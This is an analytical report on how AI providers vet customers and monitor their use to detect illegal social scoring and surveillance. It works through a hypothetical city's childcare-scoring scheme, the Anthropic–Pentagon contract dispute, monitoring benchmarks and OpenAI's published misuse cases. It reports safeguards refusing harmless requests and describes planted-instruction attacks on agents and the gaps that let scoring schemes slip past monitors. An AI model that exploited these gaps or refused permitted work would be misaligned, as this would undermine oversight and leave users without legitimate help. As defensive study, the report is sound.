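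Many lawful customers would give similar answers. The neighbouring city that ranks families by working hours, for example, also sends personal data and decides who gets a place. To tell the two apart, a reviewer could ask for the data protection impact assessment, which EU law generally requires before an organisation systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the result. Veldmar's assessment should explain why parking fines matter to childcare, and if Veldmar doesn't have one, it has skipped a legal duty.

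### Proposed duties for cloud companies

If Veldmar rents its model through a cloud company, the cloud company, not Veldmar, knows who the customer is. Several proposals would require such companies to check customers' identities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also have them record customers' intended AI projects, log their use under verified identities and deny large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified.

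In January 2024, the US Commerce Department made the most concrete attempt to require customer checks. It proposed that American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting provisions. A 2021 order still supported the identity checks, but the proposal appears to have gone no further.

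Even a finished rule of this kind would not have found the childcare scheme. An American cloud company would have recorded Veldmar as a foreign customer, verified that it was a city, and had nothing to report, because Veldmar was not training a model. Ansari finds the same gap in the compute thresholds that the EU, the US and the UK have used to decide which models need extra oversight. These thresholds all count the computing power used to train a model and ignore how the model is used. Identity records at cloud companies would help later in an investigation, when an authority needs to know which organisation was behind a reseller's account.

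### When the customer is a government

When the customer is a government, the provider knows who it is dealing with, and the contract has to limit how the model is used. For military and intelligence agencies, the contract may be the only limit, since the AI Act exempts work done exclusively for national security. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, showed how much a provider can lose over such a clause and how little of the customer's use it may be able to check.

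US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department's terms allowed more than Anthropic's ordinary terms, including analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk.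 That label comes from a law about adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

In Anthropic's view, the word "lawful" did not rule out the surveillance it feared. As Amodei argued, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life on a massive scale. The talks apparently failed over this issue. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites reporting that Anthropic would have let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under surveillance law, but wanted a binding promise not to use it on bulk commercial data about Americans. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, replied publicly that cutting off access to publicly available information would harm military readiness.

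The Pentagon's broader argument was about who should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth said Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and Michael said it had suggested that officials call it in real time for exceptions to its limits. The argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but have no say over a software company's management. But Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and the company could not veto operations if the department was free to buy elsewhere.

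The courts have split so far. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation broke the statute. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential. This exclusion keeps Claude out of the military's systems and out of contractors' work for the military. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would agree, based on three earlier cases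 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February, hours after the ban on Anthropic. It lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes". The original text also prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities. The publication Transformer objected that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had told Congress in 2021 that it buys phone location data and needs no warrant for it. Bought data might therefore not count as private, and almost any constraint would make the monitoring no longer "unconstrained".

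Wording added on 2 March to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, and expressly covers the use of commercially acquired personal data. It also excludes the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, unless they sign a new agreement.

The new text is still open to dispute because it covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. An analyst who searches a data set bought to study foreign travellers and finds half a million Americans in it could deny intending to watch them. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, has argued that "tracking" and "monitoring" could imply activity that continues over time. In that case, a single query for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight might be allowed.

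### What the provider can check

According to Judge Lin, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. A safeguard on the military version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Its ban on mass surveillance existed only in the contract. These facts helped Anthropic in court, because a company without access to a system can hardly sabotage it. They also mean that if an agency had used Claude to watch Americans, Anthropic would probably have had to learn of it from someone else, as Microsoft did in 2025 when journalists reported on an Israeli military unit's use of its cloud.

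Asking how a customer uses a model can itself be risky for the developer. One of the Pentagon's reasons for calling Anthropic a threat was that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon was referring to a remark that an unnamed executive made to a software vendor. Neither side disputes that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

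Restrictions built into Claude gave Anthropic some protection. The appeals court noted that they had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. But a model can refuse only requests it can identify as prohibited, and a request to match two lists of names can serve surveillance without mentioning it.

OpenAI claims a stronger position. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI controls, and staff with security clearance work alongside the department. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, and that it could terminate the contract after a breach. On paper, this is an advantage over a clause that nobody can check. But the contract language OpenAI has published contains no audit right and does not settle what happens if the safety software blocks a lawful request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement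 lawyer quoted by Transformer, raised the same question.

The public can't easily settle this by reading the contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept, a news site, sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. One OpenAI document included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that the company rejected the clause.

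Google reportedly accepted less control. Reuters, citing a report by The Information that it could not verify, described an agreement that requires Google to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request and gives it no right to veto lawful decisions. The agreement does state that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". If that condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons, an agency could meet it by putting an official in charge. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails.

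Ansari rated twenty ways of governing models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state. The ratings are largely one author's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and gave the same rating on five. The Pentagon contracts give little reason to doubt this conclusion. A provider may learn something from a cloud deployment with its own staff present, but a state that wanted to hide a surveillance programme could run it on another model.

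### Who loses access, and where they go

Even when customer checks work, a student, a volunteer group with no legal form or a journalist in an unserved country may be unable to pass them, and some of these people might otherwise use the models to investigate surveillance. Ownership rules also exclude companies regardless of what they do with the model. Anthropic's rule excludes a translation business with a Chinese parent company but not Veldmar.

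Small customers suffer most from closer review. If an hour-long review costs the provider €50 and the customer pays €20 a month, the review costs more than the customer pays in two months. Many providers would rather turn such a customer away or skip the questions. This is a reason to keep the extra questions short and to ask them only of customers who make decisions about people.

Customers who fail the check can go elsewhere. The Dublin firm could buy access from a reseller that asks for only a credit card, and the provider would then see only the reseller. Providers can require resellers to ask the same questions, but they have to rely on the resellers to do it. Other customers will download a model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that malicious users may turn to open-weight models as techniques that get more out of weaker models bring them closer to the best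 ones.

This leaves the provider with an awkward choice. If it refuses a doubtful customer, it can no longer see what that customer asks a model to do, but it cannot reasonably go on serving a scheme that it knows to be illegal. If the provider turned Veldmar away in the spring, the city could have the same program running on a downloaded model by the next intake, and no AI company would have any record of it.

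## Monitoring how customers use a model

As long as Veldmar rents its model directly from the provider, the provider's computers hold a record of each of the 600 families. Usage monitoring means examining such records, by software or by people, for signs that a customer is breaking the rules. Providers generally run checks that take little computing or staff time on everything, and more demanding checks on very little. They log each request, run automatic classifiers on it, add up what each account does over time, compare accounts with one another, have staff review suspicious accounts, and search for outside information about them.

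Ansari rated twenty ways of governing models in use, and fifteen of them rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially. Providers publish few details, though, and any one company may merge or skip some of these stages.

### What the provider records

The provider logs the account and time of each request. It also logs which model the customer used and how much text was sent and received, which it needs to calculate the bill. It usually logs the network address the request came from as well. Unless the contract rules it out, it may store the text itself, which consists of the standing instructions that Veldmar's programmer wrote, the family's data and the model's answer.

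Besides a burst of requests each spring, the billing data can show how much text goes in and out of the model. If each family's file were 3,000 words long and each answer 40, Veldmar's account would show 600 requests on one evening in April, each with a lot of text going in and almost none coming out. Programs that sort things into categories produce this pattern, so Veldmar's finance department would also produce it by assigning account codes to invoices, and a hospital by assigning diagnosis codes to discharge letters.

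A program that watches social media would send a steady stream of requests, because people post at all hours. A phone company that looks for complaints about its own products would do the same. Usage figures show how much text a customer sent and when, but not whether the text was about people.

### Checking one request at a time

A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores each request or answer for each category of banned use. If a score passes a threshold, the provider's system can block the answer, or let it through and flag the account for review. The main model may also refuse the request because of its own training.

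Classifiers work best when the text is dangerous whoever asks for it, as with instructions for making nerve gas. A request from Veldmar contains a surname, two parking fines, a noise complaint and a joke about the mayor, followed by an instruction to rate the household's reliability from A to E. A classifier trained on examples of social scoring might well flag it, but a very similar request could come from a charity deciding which families most need a visit, a novelist writing about a sinister town hall, or a lawyer who pastes in Veldmar's instruction to ask whether it is legal.

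OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI says its investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour rather than rely on isolated exchanges.

To find scoring schemes, a provider would probably do better if the classifier recorded features of each request instead of giving a verdict. These features could include whether the text names private individuals, whether the customer wants a rating, whether the data come from social media, and whether the request mentions a decision about the person. None of these is suspicious alone, but the provider can count them across an account.

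### Monitoring a whole conversation

Some of the missing context may be in the same conversation, especially when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as email or a web browser. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how much this context helps a monitor.

One dataset contains about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, covering two ways an agent can do harm. In one, the user requests a harmful task through steps that each look harmless. In the other, someone plants an instruction in an email or web page that the agent opens. The set also includes harmless counterparts and 1,644 transcripts in which the agent refuses partway through. The starting tasks came from earlier datasets, and Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 wrote the rest, including the replies of the simulated tools.

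The researchers then compared 17 monitor configurations. Most were language models that gave each step a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of the innocent transcripts, then measured its recall, the share of harmful transcripts it flagged. They also measured how often the first flag came at the right time, between the agent's first harmful act and the completion of the harmful goal. Four of the monitors, all running on Gemma 4, show the main results.

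| What the monitor rates | Harmful step-by-step tasks flagged | First flag at the right time, same tasks | Planted-instruction attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, seen alone | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The overall intent of the conversation so far | 96% | 17% | Could not stay within the 10% limit |
| The agent's latest action, with the conversation so far | 94% | 43% | Over 99% |
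| Passages that another model call picked out of the conversation | 93% | 50% | Over 99% |

Context clearly helps. Monitors that saw the whole conversation flagged 93% to 96% of the step-by-step tasks, while the monitor that saw only one message flagged 78%. The monitors did much worse on timing, mainly because they flagged preparatory steps before any harm had begun. Timing matters if the aim is to stop an agent from emailing stolen passwords, but it matters less for a scheme like Veldmar's, which repeats every year, so even a late flag could prevent the next round.

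Pramod and colleagues found that the monitor that rated the conversation's intent did little better than chance on planted instructions, scoring a harmful transcript above an innocent one 52% of the time. This is probably because the malicious text is in the conversation whether or not the agent obeys it. A provider therefore should not assume that a monitor designed to catch fraud will also catch social scoring.

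On most of the models tested, monitors that rated the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which it refused at the first harmful step. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because nothing harmful happened. But a refused request can be a good lead for a provider that follows an account for months, as it was in a case OpenAI published in 2026.

These results are probably better than a provider would get in practice. No large provider could have staff examine one in ten innocent conversations, and the researchers say that good scores on their test do not show that a monitor would catch a determined adversary. In Veldmar's case, the childcare program also opens a new conversation for every family, so even a monitor with access to the whole conversation would have only one family's data.

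### Adding up an account's use

The provider therefore has to look across an account's separate conversations. A program like Veldmar's sends the same fixed text every time and inserts one family's data into it. The provider's software can recognise the fixed text, count how often it recurs, estimate how many different people the inserted data covers and check what form the answers take. All of these signals also appear in lawful accounts.

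| Signal | In Veldmar's account | Lawful use with the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| One template, repeated | The same instruction 600 times | Almost any business program, including the one for invoices |
| Many named people | The parents of 600 families | A hospital writing appointment letters |
| A grade as the answer | A letter from A to E | A college marking practice essays |
| Social media text in bulk | Three years of parents' posts | A market research firm studying opinions of a new phone |
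| Personal data from unrelated sources | Fines, complaints and posts in one request | A social worker summarising a case file |

Most lawful accounts would match one or two rows, and Veldmar matches all five. The neighbouring city that ranks families by working hours, using payslips and employers' letters, matches the first three. This makes the last row the most informative. It is also the closest to the legal question of whether the data come from an unrelated context, but it is the hardest for software to check, because the software would have to work out that a parking fine has nothing to do with childcare.

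When a customer uses a model for surveillance of opinions, the model's output may be a label, such as "critical of the government", and the same names may appear day after day. A phone company that monitors complaints is interested in its phones and has little reason to follow particular authors. Newsrooms and election researchers do follow particular people, but mostly politicians and other public figures. A provider that found an account following several thousand private individuals by name would have good reason to ask why.

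Two settings could easily cause a provider to miss Veldmar. If its software looks back only 30 days, it will show one short burst but not that the burst recurs each spring. If it flags only cases involving more than, say, 10,000 named people, it will find national schemes but miss municipal ones.

### Grouping accounts, and Anthropic's Clio

Suppose a software company copies Veldmar's program and sells it to forty cities, each of which opens its own account with the provider. Each account looks small, but together they grade 24,000 families. The provider can connect them if they share a template, a payment card or a network address. Lawful accounts share these details too, for example when forty hospitals buy the same records software or thousands of programmers copy a template from a popular tutorial.

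Accounts with no details in common may still be doing the same thing, and the provider may not know in advance what to search for. In December 2024, Anthropic published a method for this problem called Clio, which finds patterns of use without requiring an analyst to read conversations. It works in these steps:

1. A Claude model writes a short description of what the user wanted in each conversation, with an instruction to leave out identifying details.
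2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers, and groups those that are close together.
3. A Claude model gives each group a title and a summary.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and checks the remaining summaries for private information.
5. The system arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

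An analyst might then see a group called "rate families' reliability from municipal records" with 40 accounts in it. In Anthropic's test on synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped the company find a network of automated accounts writing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. For such safety work, authorised staff could trace a group back to its accounts. Anthropic did not close accounts automatically based on Clio's results.

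Clio would be much less useful if Veldmar were the only customer running such a scheme, because it drops small groups to protect individual users. The childcare requests would probably end up in a large group about municipal administration. Clio's descriptions also leave out names, so a provider that wants to know how many people an account is rating has to count them separately.

In February 2025 Anthropic began using Clio to study which jobs people do with Claude. That month it also described a related method for agents that operate a computer, in which a model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can notice harm that only appears over many sessions. This method could suit Veldmar's case better because it can work within one account. Researchers at Google built Urania, a similar system with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much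 any single conversation can affect the published result. OpenAI also used automated classification in its 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, and no researcher read the messages.

These tools have mostly produced research on ordinary use, and it is hard to know how much they are used for enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes investigations that combine traditional techniques with the company's own AI tools, but does not explain how those tools work.

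### What a reviewer does with a flag

Eventually a person has to review Veldmar's file, which would contain the purpose the city stated when it signed up, the template, the counts and perhaps a dozen requests. The template might reveal the scheme if the programmer had written that families rated D or E would get places last. More likely it asks only for a grade, and the reviewer can't tell what the city does with the grade.

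An innocent account could produce almost identical requests. For example, a university team testing whether language models discriminate against immigrant families might send the model thousands of household files with fines, complaints and posts, and ask for a reliability grade each time. It would vary only the surname to see whether the grade changed. A reviewer would have to compare several requests to notice that the files repeated.

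If the requests don't settle the question, the reviewer can write to the customer. Veldmar would have to explain what the grades are for, and a city that believes it is doing nothing wrong may well answer truthfully. The provider can then accept the explanation, require changes or close the account. Writing first is usually fairer to a customer that has given its real name and address. It makes less sense when the customer has lied about who it is, because the letter would only warn it. The requests also contain information about families who never agreed to any of this, so a reviewer should read only as many as needed.

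### Matching accounts to outside information

Providers can learn a lot about an account by comparing its details with information from other sources. In a case from its October 2025 report, OpenAI banned accounts that were drafting phishing emails. One of the ChatGPT accounts was registered with an email address that outside security researchers had already reported for sending such messages.

Companies also share information with each other. OpenAI banned accounts that were writing messages for a romance scam and gave its findings to other firms. Meta, which owns Facebook, investigated further and traced the activity to a newly built scam compound in Cambodia. In another case, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), information from Meta led OpenAI to a Russian user who was writing propaganda articles for African news sites.

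For Veldmar, the useful outside information might be more mundane, such as council minutes that mention a "reliability assessment" for childcare, a contract notice, or a parent's complaint in the local paper. Such documents can also mislead. For example, a tender for "citizen scoring" may be for a satisfaction survey in which citizens score the city.

### OpenAI's published surveillance cases

By October 2025 OpenAI had publicly reported more than forty networks of accounts that had broken its rules, including scammers, hackers and propagandists. A few involved surveillance. OpenAI's terms ban using its models for communications surveillance or unauthorised monitoring of individuals, including on behalf of governments. All of these cases are OpenAI's own findings, and no court or regulator has ruled on them.

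The first is from February 2025, and OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) gives the details. The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that prompted in Chinese, during mainland Chinese business hours, and in a way that looked like people typing and not like a program. The operators were doing four things:

- They looked up public information about American think tanks and about politicians in Australia, Cambodia and the United States.
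- They had the model translate and analyse screenshots of English documents, including announcements of protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities.
- They generated comments about dissident groups such as Falun Gong, and about American politics. OpenAI could not find these comments online.
- They wrote sales material and debugged code for a tool to monitor social media.

The sales material called the tool the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". It was supposed to collect posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, pick out discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to join human rights demonstrations, and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. The operators had the model proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. The OpenAI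 investigator Ben Nimmo called it the first AI-powered surveillance tool of this kind the company had found (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool*).

But the tool did not appear to run on OpenAI's models. The model named most often in the code was a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI inferred from the operators' behaviour that they were probably in China, but could not verify the sales claims or see whether anyone had used the code. The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025) reports Meta's reply that if its model was involved, it was probably one of many available to the users, including Chinese models.

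OpenAI reported a smaller case in June 2025, in *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025). Users of accounts that were probably Chinese wrote messages for three supposed news and consulting firms, which they described as fronts for collecting intelligence. In text that resembled marketing, they claimed that the operation used machine learning and automated scraping to find influential voices on social media. OpenAI could not verify this claim either.

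OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), published in October, describes several users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One asked ChatGPT to help with project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for what the user called extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and "high-risk", a term the proposal did not define.

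Neither user had the model do any monitoring. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government body had used either tool, and in the Uyghur case it did not know what technology the user had in mind. Other users in the same report tried to investigate people directly with the model. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked for the names of the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. The model returned only public information, which did not include the funding sources or the names.

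The February 2026 case gives the most detail about how a surveillance apparatus operates. OpenAI banned an account that it linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister, and the model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

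The status report named a hashtag, and OpenAI's investigators found small numbers of posts using it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October. They then checked claims in the user's other reports, which described what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. The user mentioned a fake obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, and an X account had posted one in August 2023. The user also mentioned fake Bluesky profiles of dissidents, and the investigators found five that impersonated one man, all created on the same day. These matches make the reports much more credible than a sales brochure, though OpenAI could not check some other claims, such as that plain-clothes officers put up posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

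According to the reports, 300 people worked on such operations in the user's province alone, and teams there had tried out DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and the image recognition model YOLOv8. The reports also described using AI to monitor and profile targets, mostly with open-weight models on local machines. OpenAI concluded that Chinese law enforcement was running a large, well-funded effort to silence critics, with at least hundreds of staff, but said it could neither prove nor disprove all of the user's claims. If they are true, the monitoring happened where no provider could observe it, and OpenAI learned of it because the user asked for help wording a report.

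OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described a group of accounts that mainly produced political comments and cartoons. The users also asked for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store logs, download videos for analysis and send risk alerts. The model wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but nothing on how to collect it for surveillance. The users also requested risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai, in vocabulary resembling that of China's public security system. OpenAI inferred from this that they were probably working in the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but could not establish which organisation they belonged to.

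OpenAI announced more bans later in 2026, but these were for propaganda, not surveillance. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covered one in August. In an October case, the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

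### Why these cases are mostly paperwork

OpenAI did not find a mass surveillance or scoring system running on its models in any of these cases. Almost everything it found was text about surveillance, such as sales pitches, proposals, status reports and code being repaired. The users who looked up critics came closest to carrying out surveillance with the models, but they typed their questions one at a time. OpenAI calls its October 2025 findings a "limited snapshot" and says they fit individuals using ChatGPT better than large-scale adoption by an institution.

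The pattern in the published cases probably has a lot to do with what is easy to find. Someone drafting a sales pitch for a surveillance tool has to write down what the tool is for, while a working program only has to send the data and request a label, as Veldmar's does. The accounts also stood out because OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so any use there broke its rules, and the users' language and working hours helped to connect them. None of the published surveillance cases concerns a customer like Veldmar, which would pass every identity check. There may be few such customers, or nobody may have found them. Activity spread over several accounts or providers is harder to see because each company holds only part of it.

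One OpenAI case involved an active operation that gave each of many people a number, though it was a scam. In February 2026 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that were running a fake dating service, probably from Cambodia, aimed at men in Indonesia. An automated chatbot and human staff drew the victims in. Every day the scammers had the model write a report listing each victim, the staff assigned to him and a "kill" value, their estimate of how much money they could take from him at the end. The messages they pasted in suggested they were dealing with hundreds of victims at a time.

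On paper this resembles Veldmar's scheme, since both involve named people, a regular routine and a figure for each person that determines how the organisation treats them. OpenAI could recognise the harm because the scammers pasted in their threats and demands for payment, and at least one of them, asking ChatGPT for tax advice, gave "scammer" as an occupation. The childcare office's requests would contain no such evidence.

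## Why most alarms are false, and how to estimate what is missed

Most accounts that monitoring flags will be innocent, even with a good classifier, because very few customers run anything like Veldmar's childcare scheme.

A hypothetical provider has 500,000 business customers, 50 of whom run a deployment that its terms ban. Its software screens every account. The screen's recall (the share of violations it flags) is 80%, and its false-positive rate (the share of innocent accounts it flags) is 0.5%. It therefore flags 40 of the 50 violators and about 2,500 innocent customers. Its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 40 out of 2,540, or 1.6%.

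The provider then checks the flagged accounts again, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. This leaves 36 real cases and 125 innocent customers, so precision rises to 22%. Together, the two stages find 72% of the violations.

The table shows what happens if the same software and staff face a different number of violations.

| Real cases among 500,000 customers | Screen flags (real / innocent) | Precision | Left after second check (real / innocent) | Precision |
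|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 / 2,475 | 62% | 3,600 / 124 | 97% |
| 50 | 40 / 2,500 | 1.6% | 36 / 125 | 22% |
| 5 | 4 / 2,500 | 0.2% | 3 or 4 / 125 | 3% |

A better classifier helps less than one might hope. If there are 50 real cases, increasing the screen's recall to 100% would raise its precision only from 1.6% to 2%, and halving its false-positive rate instead would raise it to 3.1%. For half the flags to be real, the screen could wrongly flag only about 40 accounts in half a million.

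The calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. Before any screening, the odds that a given customer is breaking the rule are 1 to 10,000. Each flag multiplies the odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate. This ratio is 160 for the screen, which raises the odds to about 1 to 62, and 18 for the second check, which raises them to about 1 to 3.5.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where they estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. If that share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of detections false. Violations in the invented example are ten times rarer.

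Nobody knows how common illegal scoring schemes are among AI customers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a hint about rule-breaking in general. It describes a project that collected more than 750,000 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users configure and publish) and found thousands that broke platform rules. The share that broke any rule was probably around 1% or less.

### What the false alarms cost

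Suppose the second check takes a reviewer half an hour per account, and a full investigation of each remaining account takes six hours. Checking the 2,540 flagged accounts then takes 1,270 hours, and investigating the 161 that remain takes another 966. The total of 2,236 hours is well over a year's work for one person, or 62 hours for each real case found. If there are only five real cases, the total barely falls, to about 2,000 hours, and each one found takes more than 500.

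False alarms also intrude on innocent customers. If reviewers open a dozen requests per account, they will read about 30,000 requests from 2,500 businesses that did nothing wrong, and many of those requests will contain personal data.

These figures cover a single run. If the provider ran the screen every month and the false alarms fell on different accounts each time, it would flag about 29,000 innocent customers in a year. In practice, the screen would flag the same harmless programs repeatedly, so the provider can save work by recording which accounts it has cleared. Clearances should be temporary, because a customer can start a new project on an old account.

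### Where to set the threshold

The provider chooses the score at which the screen flags an account. In the table below, the middle row is the screen described above, and the strict row is invented. The loose row uses the 94% recall and 10% false-positive rate that Pramod and colleagues measured for one of their monitors.

| Threshold | Real cases flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Hours for the second check | Extra innocent accounts per extra real case |
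|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25 | 250 | 138 | 10 |
| Middle | 40 | 2,500 | 1,270 | 150 |
| Loose | 47 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 6,800 |

The last column matters most. Moving from the strict setting to the middle one finds 15 more cases, with added review work that some providers would accept. Finding the next seven would take about sixteen full-time reviewers working for a year. Pramod and colleagues point out that in practice providers are limited by the number of reviewers they have rather than by a precision target.

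The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. The middle setting is defensible if a flag only starts a second check. If a flag closes the account automatically, more than 98% of the customers who lost access at that setting would be innocent.

How many false alarms a developer will accept also depends on how much harm a missed case could do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws, so one missed user could do enormous damage. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it expected the model's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, and that they might interrupt legitimate work, some of it apparently unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in SecureBio's tests of biology requests, the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for its predecessor,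 but also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Veldmar's scheme does its harm more slowly and repeats every year, which is an argument for a stricter threshold than OpenAI's. That argument is limited because a screen that missed Veldmar this year will probably miss it next year for the same reason.

Some monitors cannot be set strictly enough to keep false positives low. Pramod and colleagues tested monitors that score suspicion from 1 to 10. If 3% of innocent accounts get a 10, no threshold can bring false positives below 3% unless it flags nobody. In tests on attacks that used planted instructions, one monitor still flagged 63% of the innocent transcripts at its strictest usable setting.

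### Why the second check needs different evidence

The 5% false-positive rate of the second check is the least certain number in the example. The 2,500 innocent accounts that reach this check already look like scoring schemes. They include the charity, the college and the university team whose requests resemble Veldmar's. If the second check is another language model reading the same requests, the same features are likely to mislead it. If it wrongly confirms 40% of these accounts instead of 5%, 1,000 innocent customers remain beside the 36 real cases, and precision falls from 22% to 3.5%.

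The second check should therefore use information that the screen did not, such as the purpose the customer stated at sign-up, public records, or the customer's reply to a letter.

OpenAI applies a similar idea to biological misuse. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests separately from the classifiers that watch it, to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Its monitor also has two tiers, a fast classifier that recognises the topic and a slower reasoning model that judges the content. Both tiers examine the conversation itself, which makes sense for biology because the text can be dangerous on its own, unlike a social score such as a grade from A to E.

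A discreet scheme leaves little outside evidence, so if reviewers dismissed every account they couldn't connect to a public document, they would be most likely to miss the best-hidden cases.

The check can leave some cases undecided. *SIRF* (2026) describes a risk-control system for online content in which a second model re-examines what a simpler model has flagged. The second model escalates about 10% of the flagged items and releases those it classifies as harmless with high confidence, which amount to about 20% of the simpler model's false positives. Everything else stays under the original restrictions. An AI provider could sort accounts the same way, though it should set a date to review the undecided ones again.

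### Why tests overstate recall

A provider can measure recall only on violations it knows about. It will have few real examples of social scoring, so its staff will write some. They will probably write a request to calculate a citizen's social credit score, which the classifier will catch. Veldmar's programmer instead asked for a household's reliability, which the classifier could miss, so the measured recall may be too high.

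Past cases are more realistic, but they include only those that somebody found. OpenAI tests its biology and cybersecurity monitor on borderline conversations from real use, cases from its own investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not seen in practice. This mixture is sensible, but it still cannot include real violations that nobody noticed.

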